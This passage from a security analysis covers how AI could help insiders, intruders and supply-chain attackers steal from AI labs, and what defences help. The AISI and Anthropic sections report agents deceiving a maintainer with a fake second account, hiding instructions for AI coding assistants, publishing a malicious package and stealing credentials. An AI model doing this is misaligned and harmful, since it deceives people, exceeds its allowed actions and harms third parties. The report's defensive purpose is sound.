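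A worker who wanted only wages can also become more dangerous later. Other people would pay for access to the lab's files, and the North Korean government could order the worker to copy them. The lab would then have an insider working for a state in a job it had considered low risk.

### Whether AI helps insiders more than outsiders

An engineer like Ding needs little help from AI. Ding understood the documents, had permission to open them and found a simple way to remove them. He began uploading them in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

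AI could do much more for an insider without technical skill. A support worker may not know which of a thousand documents describes a valuable training method, and an AI model can explain them. The worker may also lack permission to open the most valuable ones. AISI's experiments are worrying here because, on two of its practice networks, AISI gave the model a foothold, as an employee's laptop would, and measured how far it could get.

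Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unskilled outsider has a 5% chance of getting into a lab's network and, once inside, a 10% chance of reaching its secrets, for an overall chance of 0.5%. An unskilled insider is already in the network, so their overall chance is 10%. If AI raises the chance of getting in to 20% and the chance of reaching the secrets to 50%, the outsider's overall chance rises twentyfold, to 10%, while the insider's rises only fivefold but reaches 50%.

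So AI increases the danger from an outsider by a larger proportion, but the absolute increase is larger for a disloyal insider. A lab probably has very few disloyal insiders and many outsiders to worry about, so outsiders could still account for more of the added risk.

Insiders also have more to lose than outsiders, who can often try again after a failed attempt. An AI agent that explores the network from an employee's account leaves traces under that employee's name, and if the attempt fails, the employee could be fired and jailed. Employees wary of this risk may stick to files they can already open, where AI helps least.

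False applicants avoid most of that risk. They have an employee's access, and AI provides the skill they lack. The name in the records belongs to somebody else, and the worker may be in a country that won't extradite them. If caught, they can apply elsewhere under another name.

A lab can limit how much its own AI tools help an insider. An internal assistant that can search every document would let a support worker find secrets just by asking. The assistant should open only documents that its user is allowed to open, and the lab should log its searches under that user's name.

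### What the known cases leave out

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge described Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". He used a personal account in his own name, uploaded more files after getting away with the first thousand, and promoted his company at a conference. A more careful thief could have avoided all three mistakes, and Google might never have learned of the theft.

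Known cases overrepresent careless thieves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all thieves are careless and half are careful, and that companies catch 50% of the careless ones but only 5% of the careful ones. Ten out of every eleven known thieves would then be careless. A lab that studied only the known cases would design its defences for careless thieves, even though careful ones are more likely to escape detection.

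Uploads leave records, but a researcher who memorises a training method and uses it at the next job leaves almost none. Known cases therefore make copied files look more important, relative to remembered ideas, than they probably are. Large laptop farms are probably overrepresented too, since 90 laptops in one house are easier to find than one laptop in a relative's home.

Employers and prosecutors also influence which cases become public. A company may settle quietly rather than tell investors that it lost its secrets, and US prosecutors have put particular effort into cases connected with China. The nationalities of convicted engineers are therefore poor evidence about who steals. A lab that used nationality as a guide would insult many loyal employees and give too little attention to people like the helper in Arizona.

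Court cases are more reliable as evidence of what is possible. Ding's case proves that one engineer without special tools could take more than 1,000 files from a company with strong security and go unnoticed for over a year and a half. It can't show how long a careful employee using a good AI model could go unnoticed.

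## Entering buildings and reaching hardware

Recording a meeting leaves fewer traces on a company's network than uploading files. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over an audio recorder in an executive meeting room. They allege that he used AI systems to choose the room and build the recorder. He has not been convicted.

If the prosecutors are right, the person on site got the necessary knowledge from AI. Physical attacks still depend heavily on people, but attackers can hire strangers online to run errands, and AI agents have begun hiring them too. It is much harder to hire someone who is allowed into the room the attacker needs to reach.

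### The recorder at OpenAI

Alfozan, a Saudi national, joined OpenAI in July 2025. The US Department of Justice alleges in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) that on about 28 September 2026 he wrapped a recorder in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television in a room where executives discussed unpublished research and product plans. Staff found it two days later, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October.

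The room had no camera at the time. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports that cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near it on ten days in September. *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (ABC News, 2026) gives the number as about half a dozen occasions. OpenAI then added a camera, which filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October. The same day, he left a bag in a printer room, and security staff found his wallet, his ID and a second recording device in it.

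About six weeks before the recorder was installed, Alfozan allegedly asked OpenAI's internal AI assistant which meeting rooms held six or more people and where the company met external partners. From 24 September, four days before the installation, someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife asked for help building an audio recorder and encrypting its memory card. Prosecutors attribute those requests to Alfozan and have not charged his wife.

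It's unclear how much the AI helped. Alfozan had studied at MIT and Berkeley and could probably have built a recorder without it. OpenAI called the device sophisticated, but Gioino describes its main part as a thumb-sized circuit board from a Chinese manufacturer. AI probably saved Alfozan some time, and the same help would be more useful to a cleaner with no technical training. It's also unclear whether the device captured any conversation, because investigators couldn't recover or decrypt any files from its memory card.

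OpenAI said it had used its own models to work out where the device came from, and that it had no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors later added that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. If so, besides the recorder, he used methods that needed no special equipment.

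### What the courts have heard so far

Alfozan faces one charge of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He is not charged with spying, though The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties* reported in October that the FBI was considering economic espionage charges.

Prosecutors say he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture. They also say he was days from flying to Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). His lawyers replied that he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation and planned to spend his paternity leave there. They added that he had an interview for US citizenship the following month.

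On 19 October Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Five weeks later Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that Tse saw "no spy story" in the case at that point. The conditions included an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

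Prosecutors asked the court the next day to revoke his release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that a hearing was due on 3 December. OpenAI had the same security problem whoever the recordings were for, because one of its own employees could get into a room he had no legitimate reason to enter.

### Getting into an office, or close enough

An outsider first has to get into the building. Companies sometimes pay security testers to try this, and even they risk arrest, though they carry a letter from the owner that a real intruder wouldn't have. In 2019, Iowa's court system hired two testers to break into its buildings, but a county sheriff arrested them inside a courthouse. They spent a night in jail, and prosecutors took months to drop the charges.

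Sometimes an attacker only needs to get close to a building. In 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers in The Hague with a car full of equipment for breaking into wireless networks, parked beside the headquarters of the international chemical weapons watchdog. The Netherlands expelled them and published their names and passport photographs.

Four years later, hackers from the same Russian agency got just as close to a target in Washington without travelling there. The security company Volexity found that they had broken into the network of an organisation across the street, taken over a computer there and used its wireless connection to reach the target's Wi-Fi. They had already stolen a valid password, and the Wi-Fi network didn't require a second proof of identity.

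This is good evidence that physical presence isn't a fixed barrier. The Russian officers needed a radio near the building, and they used the one in a neighbour's computer. Breaking into the neighbour's computer is ordinary network intrusion, which AI can now do. A lab can close this gap by making its Wi-Fi as hard to log in to as its other systems.

Hijacked office equipment is useful for the same reason. Laptops, phones and video-conferencing systems have microphones, and an attacker who controls one may not need to plant anything. Alfozan's alleged method makes most sense in a room where attackers can't easily take over the existing microphones.

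### Laptops and phones outside the office

Staff take their devices to hotels, conferences and their own homes, where no guard checks who comes in. A thief who takes a switched-off laptop usually gets only encrypted data. Someone who has the laptop for a few minutes and then puts it back may do more harm, by altering it to capture the owner's password at the next login. Security researchers call this an "evil maid" attack because a hotel cleaner would have the opportunity.

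The cleaner wouldn't need to understand the tool, only plug it in. An expert could prepare it in advance, and an AI system might be able to do much of that preparation. Modern laptops make this harder by checking their own software when they start. A lab can also lend travelling staff a nearly empty laptop, so a successful attack yields little.

### Data centres

A leading lab's weights sit in data centres, which are much harder to enter than offices. Visitors typically pass a guard, a badge reader and a locked inner door, and the servers stand in locked cages or rooms. But many people still need to go in, including repair technicians, electricians and cleaners. Labs also rent much of their computing power, so another company often chooses the guards and vets the technicians.

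Intruders have occasionally succeeded by force. In 2007 masked robbers cut through a wall of a Chicago data centre with a power saw, attacked the night manager and took about 20 servers. It was at least the fourth break-in there in about two years. A modern site that holds a leading lab's weights should be far better guarded, and the owner would notice such a robbery at once.

A person in the building can avoid one of the lab's best defences, an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. Suppose, for illustration, that a model takes up two terabytes and the limit is one gigabyte an hour. Copying the model out over the network would take 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks, but someone inside could carry it out on a disk that fits in a pocket.

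Encryption is the usual defense against hardware theft, because the data on a stolen disk is unreadable without the key. Networks can also encrypt data as it travels. But a processor has to work on unencrypted data, so an AI model's weights are exposed while the model runs.

### Encrypting data while a chip uses it

Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts everything it sends from there to the server's memory. Other software on the machine and the cloud company's administrators can't read that data.

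The owner of the data also needs to know that the protection is real. In a process called attestation, each processor uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement about what hardware and software is running. A lab can check the statement before it sends the key that unlocks its weights. An attacker who steals the processor's secret key can forge the statement and trick the lab into unlocking its weights on an unprotected machine.

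In 2025 academic researchers published three physical attacks on this technology: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains how two of them work. Battering RAM makes several memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so the attacker can reach data that should not be accessible. TEE.fail records encrypted data as it passes and looks for patterns. WireTap does the same on an older type of memory.

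The patterns exist because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer who sees an encrypted value repeat knows that the data has repeated. When a program is using a secret key, enough repeats can reveal the key. An older Intel design for consumer computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack. Changing the server chips to do the same would require new hardware.

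Even RAND's weakest category of attacker could afford the equipment. Battering RAM's interposer cost about $50, and the WireTap and TEE.fail setups each cost under $1,000. Such attackers would still lack the expertise and, above all, a way to reach the server.

TEE.fail is the most relevant to AI labs because it works on recent servers. Leading AI chips have their memory in the same package as the processor, so an attacker can't easily insert a board between the two. But the researchers showed that an attestation key stolen from a server's main processor could also undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips.

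Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise their products will stop physical attacks of this kind. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version, similarly says that the design relies on whoever houses the machine not to tamper with it, and that the attacks confirm this trust is necessary. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argues that the technology should protect against physical attacks too, because customers otherwise have to trust the cloud company without proof that the company has the machine.

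I think the manufacturers are right about what they promised, but a lab also needs protection from bribed technicians. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack because someone has to install the interposer by hand. It proposes that organisations vouch for particular machines, while *Proof of Cloud* (2025) looks at how a customer can verify which data centre a machine is in. Either check would make a stolen key less useful to an attacker running a server outside the approved site, but neither stops an insider there.

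Attacking hardware doesn't always require physical access either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting a root secret, used to derive other keys, from AMD's Milan server processors using software alone. A lab therefore can't assume that keeping a secret inside a chip protects it from hackers or AI.

Experts outside the chip industry still want this technology. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank ways of improving AI security. Respondents ranked confidential computing fourth for importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights eighth, but included neither among the six options they considered most cost-effective.

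### Hiring someone to go in

AI agents have no bodies, but they can pay people to do physical tasks through RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an early case in which an agent helping to run a convention paid a person to deliver more beer when it was running low.

The early market on RentAHuman was smaller than the publicity suggested. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job adverts, but *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found only 303 public, active listings on 20 February. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter looked for work on the site for two days and earned nothing. The company's profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, describes newer projects, including a laundromat with an AI manager.

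*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks advertised on 31 May, nearly all on RentAHuman. About 49% asked for physical action and 37% wanted a photo as proof. Accounts labelled as agents or bots were more likely than human accounts to ask for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks (75% against 55%). The study covers only the adverts, so it doesn't show how many tasks anyone completed. But a request to photograph a building wouldn't stand out among these adverts, and a lab should assume that attackers can cheaply learn anything visible from the street.

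States hired strangers online before AI agents did. In March 2024 arsonists set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, a small-time British drug dealer, had arranged the attack with Russia's Wagner group over the messaging app Telegram and found others to carry it out. A court sentenced him to 17 years in prison. The alleged stalker of Palantir's employees also took instructions over Telegram, according to investigators.

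Those messages did not obviously require a human handler. An AI system could find a recruit, give instructions, check a photo of the result and send payment, though there is no known case of one directing a crime this way. If the recruit is arrested, the organiser abroad loses very little.

But arson is a poor guide to theft, because an arsonist can burn a warehouse from outside without first gaining anyone's trust. A stranger hired to steal from a lab would not get past reception. Hired amateurs are therefore a bigger worry for a lab that fears sabotage, such as damage to a data centre's power supply, than for one that mainly fears theft.

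### Robots as intruders

Drones can already reach places that people can't. In 2022 the security researcher Greg Linares described two drones that had landed on the roof of a US financial company, carrying equipment to break into its wireless network. Linares didn't name the company, so the account is hard to check. A person presumably flew the drones, but the pilot didn't have to get past a guard or risk being caught on the roof.

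Robots are getting better at handling objects, and Boston Dynamics sells a four-legged robot with an arm that can open doors. But a guard will stop an unfamiliar robot in a corridor much sooner than an unfamiliar person with a laptop bag. That won't change until robots are common in offices and data centres, however well they handle objects. Attackers then won't need to bring their own, because they can try to hack a cleaning or repair robot that already belongs there. A lab that buys such robots should treat them as insiders, because they carry cameras and can move around the building.

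### What stays scarce

Permission to be inside a building is the hardest thing for an attacker to get. An AI system can't easily get an access badge, but it can look for people who already have one, including guards, caterers and cleaners on modest wages.

Quick judgement is becoming less scarce. Experience helps when an intruder has seconds to answer a guard's question or decide whether to abandon the job. But an AI system could listen through an earpiece and suggest what to say, and because the intruder would speak the words, the unnatural rhythm of AI voices wouldn't alert the guard. Advice wouldn't stop an intruder from being nervous or careless, though. If prosecutors are right, the worst mistake in the OpenAI case was leaving a bag with an ID card and a second recorder in a shared room.

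Many people will risk arrest for money, as the London case shows, but far fewer will if they have a badge and a salary to lose. Attackers need someone who has a badge and is willing to take that risk, and AI helps mostly by making such a person easier to find.

| Step | Grade | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a room | Done in the field, with a person involved, if the OpenAI allegations are true | Alleged questions to OpenAI's internal assistant | The allegations are unproven |
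| Building a recorder | Done in the field, with a person involved, if the OpenAI allegations are true | Alleged requests to a chatbot | Whether the engineer needed the help |
| Hiring a helper | Done in the field, for harmless errands | The beer delivery | Whether helpers would knowingly commit a crime for an AI |
| Entering a guarded room | Not shown | None | Robots attract attention |
| Fitting hardware to a server | Not shown | None | Some attacks may need only software |
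| Transcribing a recording | Shown in tests | AI phone systems that transcribe speech | Poor sound from a hidden device |

### Making presence less useful

A sweep is a search for hidden devices. Radio detectors can find a device while it transmits, but a recorder that only stores sound may not emit a radio signal, so someone also has to search the room by eye, including places like behind the television. If staff swept a room once a week, a recorder planted at a random moment would be there for three and a half days on average before the next sweep. Searching just before an important meeting and then guarding the door would be better than searching more often at random times.

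Keeping quiet after finding a device can also help a lab catch whoever planted it. The owner of a recorder that stores sound may have to come back for it. OpenAI's new camera filmed Alfozan five days after staff found the first device. Without that footage, prosecutors would have to rely more on evidence that he had been near the room.

Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room at OpenAI, but a booking restriction doesn't stop other people from walking in. A lab can address the problem earlier by holding its most sensitive meetings in a few locked rooms, admitting only people on a list, and keeping out phones and unnecessary electronics. Not every employee should be able to look up where those meetings happen through the lab's internal AI assistant.

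Tamper protection does the same job for hardware. Seals show that someone has opened a case, and sensors can detect the opening and erase the keys inside. An attacker normally has to switch a server off to fit an interposer, so after an unexplained shutdown, someone should inspect the machine before it handles weights again. Data centres restart servers often, and a tired technician may dismiss an alert. The lab could reduce that risk by blocking the server's access to its keys until someone has inspected it.

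Escorts help only if they understand what they are watching. A guard may not be able to tell a replacement memory module from one with an extra board underneath, so the escort for a repair should be another technician. Even the company's own staff should have a second technician with them when they work on the servers that hold weights. This is expensive, and two people can still conspire, but an attacker then has to recruit both of them or get the hardware altered before it reaches the building.

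## Compromising suppliers, contractors and open-source software

An attacker who can't break into a lab directly may be able to compromise something the lab buys or downloads. Labs build their systems partly from open-source code that outsiders maintain, pay other companies to produce training data and test models, and run everything on equipment that other companies made.

Human attackers matter more in some of these three routes than in others. Malicious software packages can already spread without a human operator. An attack through a vendor may need only one careless or willing person with a login. Tampering with hardware requires someone to handle the equipment before delivery, so human attackers will probably keep their edge there longest.

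### How a stranger took over XZ Utils

Anyone can read open-source software and propose changes to it. A maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, decides which changes to accept. Since the 2000s, Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils, an open-source file-compression tool that many Linux systems include.

Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a harmless first improvement in October 2021 and kept sending more. The following spring, a "Jigar Kumar" complained that Collin was too slow to accept Jia Tan's work. Collin replied that XZ was an unpaid hobby and that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. A "Dennis Ens" said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand over part of the project.

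Kumar's and Ens's email addresses never appeared anywhere else online, so the two were probably fake identities created to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control. Securelist, Kaspersky's security research site, treats all three names as part of one pressure campaign. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly.

In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of XZ with a back door that let the attacker run any command on certain Linux systems without logging in. Most of the malicious code sat in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release that people downloaded but not in the public source code, where other developers might have read it.

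Andres Freund, a software engineer, found the back door 33 days later while investigating why logins were using too much processing power. It had reached test versions of the Debian and Fedora operating systems, but not the stable versions that most of their users run.

Other attackers may have tried the same approach. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* reports that two open-source foundations warned soon afterwards of similar takeover attempts against JavaScript projects.

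### An AI agent tries to persuade a maintainer

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code into another open-source project during a test in which AISI had asked it to break into a practice network. AISI had given the agent internet access and switched off some of the model's safety filters.

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours, according to Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, searched the internet for terms from its fictional exercise and found myNetwork, a real program unrelated to the test. It wrongly concluded that the practice network would install myNetwork's next update, and sent the maintainer a bug fix with malicious code hidden inside.

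Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the code and posted a warning. The agent denied everything, then used a second account, supposedly belonging to a German engineer called Lena Brandt, to say that the update was clean. According to a summary of its reasoning reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent planned to wait a few minutes between the two comments so that the second would look independent. It also emailed two developers under false names and hid instructions for any AI coding assistants they used.

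Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone", according to Carrier Management (2026). He asked Claude to check the code and stood by his accusation. The maintainer rejected the update. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Demir had also run the code in an isolated environment.

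AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions that went beyond the test, in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere, partly because some agents found and reused accounts that others had left behind.

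Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI thinks it did so because it pursued its task so persistently. But AISI had told it to attack something, and an error in some of the prompts ruled out the intended way in. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. That is a fair objection to calling the agent "rogue", but it matters less for judging what an attacker could do with such an agent, since an attacker would ask for the deception.

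### What the person did better

Jia Tan spent 28 months on the attack before releasing the back door, while the agent demanded trust within hours. But the agent was trying to solve a puzzle and had no reason to wait. AI is good at fixing bugs, so an attacker could set agents to help hundreds of neglected projects at once, which a team of people could hardly do, and then see which maintainers offered the agents more responsibility.

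An attacker who started such a campaign in July 2026 and worked at Jia Tan's pace would not plant the back door until November 2028, so the lack of a known case so far is very weak evidence that nobody is trying.

Jia Tan was also more credible than the agent's accounts. By the time Kumar and Ens complained, Collin had accepted several changes from Jia Tan, whom he knew as a helpful contributor. The agent's accounts were new, and one vouched for the other. However, Jia Tan seems to have earned this credibility entirely through code and messages, both of which AI can produce.

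The two attacks failed for different reasons. Demir and the maintainer stopped the agent before anyone installed its code. Jia Tan got past the maintainer, but the back door slowed logins and caused errors that made other developers curious. AI could help an attacker find such faults by testing a back door on many systems before release. An attacker with Jia Tan's patience and an AI system's testing skills might do better than either Jia Tan or the agent did alone.

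AISI warns that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance. Many small projects have a single tired maintainer and nobody as vigilant as Demir.

### Packages that spread without anyone's trust

Many attackers steal a maintainer's credentials instead of winning the maintainer's trust. Programmers download packages of ready-made code from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Anyone with a package's publishing credentials can release a new version, and many computers will install it automatically.

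In *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, Trent (2026) explains how a worm, a program that copies itself, spreads through software packages. When someone installs an infected package, the worm searches their computer for publishing credentials and uses them to release infected versions of every package that person controls. After the first break-in, this cycle repeats without any further action by the attacker.

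A worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm this way in September 2025, infecting hundreds of packages. Another, ChainDrop, followed in August 2026. *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026) reports 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages, the most popular of which had 154 million downloads a week. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a much higher count from the security company Aikido. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) puts the infected packages' combined installs at more than two billion a month. Most of those installs would have been of clean versions.

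Attackers also reuse old worms. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that Aikido found a known Shai-Hulud payload in four new npm releases in September 2026, after a gap of 111 days.

A worm can spread without AI, since ordinary code can search for a password and publish a file. AI is more useful for the first break-in. daily.dev describes hackerbot-claw, an AI-powered bot that attacked the automated build systems of seven open-source projects over a week and ran its own code in at least five. One of its victims was Trivy, a popular security scanner.

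AI can also publish malicious packages without breaking into anything. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5 found made-up instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It created the package, with malicious code inside, and uploaded it to the real PyPI. It needed an email address to register there, and first tried to get a phone number so it could open an email account. It couldn't find a free number or get the money to pay for one, but it eventually found a free email provider that worked.

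The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware. Mythos 5 stole that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. The model had wrongly concluded that all this was part of a simulation.

An attacker needs no patience or credibility to use these methods, but they are hard to aim at a particular target. Mythos 5 had no information that the security company existed. A spy who wants one lab's secrets would have to hope that someone there installs the package, then find the lab's credentials among thousands of others, though AI can do that sorting quickly. The bigger problem is that a worm attracts attention within hours, which may be enough time to steal a password but is much too short for a quiet, year-long operation.

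### Vendors and contractors

A vendor may hold a lab's secrets or have access to its systems. Two connected incidents in 2026 show that an attacker can exploit this without touching the lab's own network.

The first began with Trivy, the scanner that hackerbot-claw also broke into, though the same people weren't necessarily responsible. A criminal group called TeamPCP used Trivy to steal the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to AI models. Datadog Security Labs describes this as one step in a campaign that had already compromised several other tools. On 24 March TeamPCP published two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys.

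LiteLLM's founders said the malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes (Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*). PyPI (2026) runs the registry, and its figure of 2 hours 32 minutes is probably more reliable. PyPI also estimates that computers normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, and that 40–50% of installs take the newest version automatically. At those rates, computers would have installed the malicious versions between 100,000 and 130,000 times, with many of those installs on automated systems that install the same package repeatedly.

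One victim was Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples.

It's less certain that the thieves got any AI secrets. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), citing Wired, reports that the stolen data may have included details of how labs choose and label their training data. Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI kept working with Mercor as it investigated. Meta's pause suggests it took the risk seriously, but doesn't prove it lost anything. Mercor worked for several competing labs, so one theft could have exposed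 secrets from all of them.

The second incident came in April, when Anthropic gave a small number of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Members of a private online forum started using the model on the day Anthropic announced it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they guessed the model's web address. Fortune (2026) adds that they based the guess on details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor.

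Bloomberg based this account on one unnamed person, but also saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor. The group could use the model but did not get its weights, and reportedly didn't use it for hacking.

The Mythos Preview case required very little human skill. An AI system could have guessed the address just as well. The group's main advantage was a member with a contractor's login, which an attacker could also get by phishing, theft or bribery.

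Companies that test new models need particular care because labs give them early access to dangerous capabilities. In the test in which Mythos 5 reached PyPI, Anthropic and its partner Irregular both believed the model had no internet access. Anthropic found the mistake only when it reviewed old records, and concluded that vendors' systems need the same extra monitoring and protection as its own.

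### Hardware tampering before delivery

To tamper with a server before it reaches a lab, an attacker has to control a factory or repair centre, or intercept the shipment. They then have to open the machine, add or replace a part, close it without leaving marks and send it on before anybody notices the delay. The altered machine must also pass the customer's tests and later get stolen data out.

Intelligence services carried out the best-documented cases. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers, installed surveillance devices in it and repackaged it. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened encryption machines to governments for decades. In 2024 thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon because Israel had hidden explosives in them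 before Hezbollah bought them.

These cases prove that states can tamper with hardware and keep the tampering secret for years. Doing so takes a lot of organisation, including warehouses, front companies and people who can sell to a suspicious customer. None of the cases shows that anyone has altered an AI lab's servers.

In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had put tiny chips on circuit boards made for the server company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and it remains unproven because nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

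AI could help design a hidden part, or break into a delivery company's computers to find the right parcel, but someone still has to open the parcel. An attacker can sometimes avoid this by changing a device's built-in software through an update. This turns a hardware attack into a software attack, which AI is much better at. In 2018 hackers broke into the update system of the computer maker ASUS and sent malicious code to hundreds of thousands of machines, although they were targeting only about 600.

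### How long people will keep an edge

| Step | Grade | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a project's build system | Done in the field | Hackerbot-claw | How much a person directed it |
| Publishing a malicious package | Shown in tests | Mythos 5's upload to PyPI | Whether it would reach a chosen target |
| Spreading between packages | Done in the field, without AI | ChainDrop | Little |
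| Winning a maintainer's trust | Not shown | One failed attempt, in AISI's tests | Whether AI could keep up a false identity for years |
| Using a vendor's stolen login | Done in the field, against other targets | AI intrusions that used stolen passwords | Whether the vendor would notice |
| Altering hardware before delivery | Not shown | None | It takes someone with access to the equipment |

Human attackers have already lost their edge in software compromises that rely on stolen credentials. They may still be better than AI at winning a maintainer's trust, but that advantage could disappear within a year or two. The agent in AISI's test mainly lacked a track record and the judgement to wait, and an attacker can supply both with better instructions and more time.

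AI can already steal and use passwords, so human attackers matter mainly when getting a vendor login requires recruiting a contractor, who may be easier to bribe than the lab's own staff.

Human attackers should keep their edge in compromising hardware for many years, because better AI models don't give an attacker access to a warehouse. The edge would shrink if hackable robots took over factories and delivery centres. But few attackers benefit from it today, because hardly anyone except a capable state can carry out this kind of attack.

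### Checking software before using it

A lab can pin its packages, which means setting its computers to install only one exact version of each. LiteLLM said that pinned dependencies in its official ready-made image protected the customers using it in March, according to METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*.

Someone eventually has to update a pinned version, and the new one may be malicious. After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system with isolated environments and stronger checks (LiteLLM's *Security Update*, 2026). *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers still compromised LiteLLM again on 21 October and published another version that stole credentials. This time they also added the malicious version to the registry for ready-made images.

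Waiting a few days before installing a new version helps against such attacks, because someone else may spot the problem first. Willison (2026) says this is probably the best defence currently available. A one-week delay would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM versions from March, which lasted less than three hours, but not the XZ back door, which lasted 33 days.

But a lab that waits a week for every update leaves known flaws open to the fast AI-assisted attacks described earlier. It could skip the wait for urgent security fixes and have an engineer, helped by an AI model, read the changes before installing them.

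Reproducible builds can reveal when a downloaded package contains code that isn't in the project's public source, a risk that *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) discusses in connection with LiteLLM. If a build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the same source code in the same way gets an identical file, so a lab can build the package itself and compare the result with the published version.

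That comparison could have exposed the extra script in XZ. It wouldn't have helped if the attacker had put the entire back door in the public source code, because both copies would have contained it. The ChainDrop attackers published a malicious release through a popular package's official build process, so a record showing that the package came from the right place would have looked fine.

Many companies keep approved packages on an internal server so that employees don't download them directly from the internet. This gives the company one place to check packages, but it also gives attackers a valuable target. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's agents used the company's own package server as a message board for weeks.

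### Limiting what suppliers can reach

A lab can give each contractor a separate account with a hardware login key and close the account as soon as the work ends. It should never rely on a secret web address for protection, since people can guess addresses. The contractor's account should open only the model or files needed for the job, and the lab should do its own monitoring for unusual use, because the vendor may not notice it. A testing company could use the model only on the lab's own systems, which is less convenient for the company but leaves fewer places to protect.

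Data suppliers' access to information is harder to limit because they need to know what the lab wants. A lab could divide a project among several suppliers without explaining how the pieces fit together. The experts producing the data may then do worse work, so this is probably worthwhile only for the most valuable training methods. Deleting old instructions and data from a supplier's systems has much smaller drawbacks.

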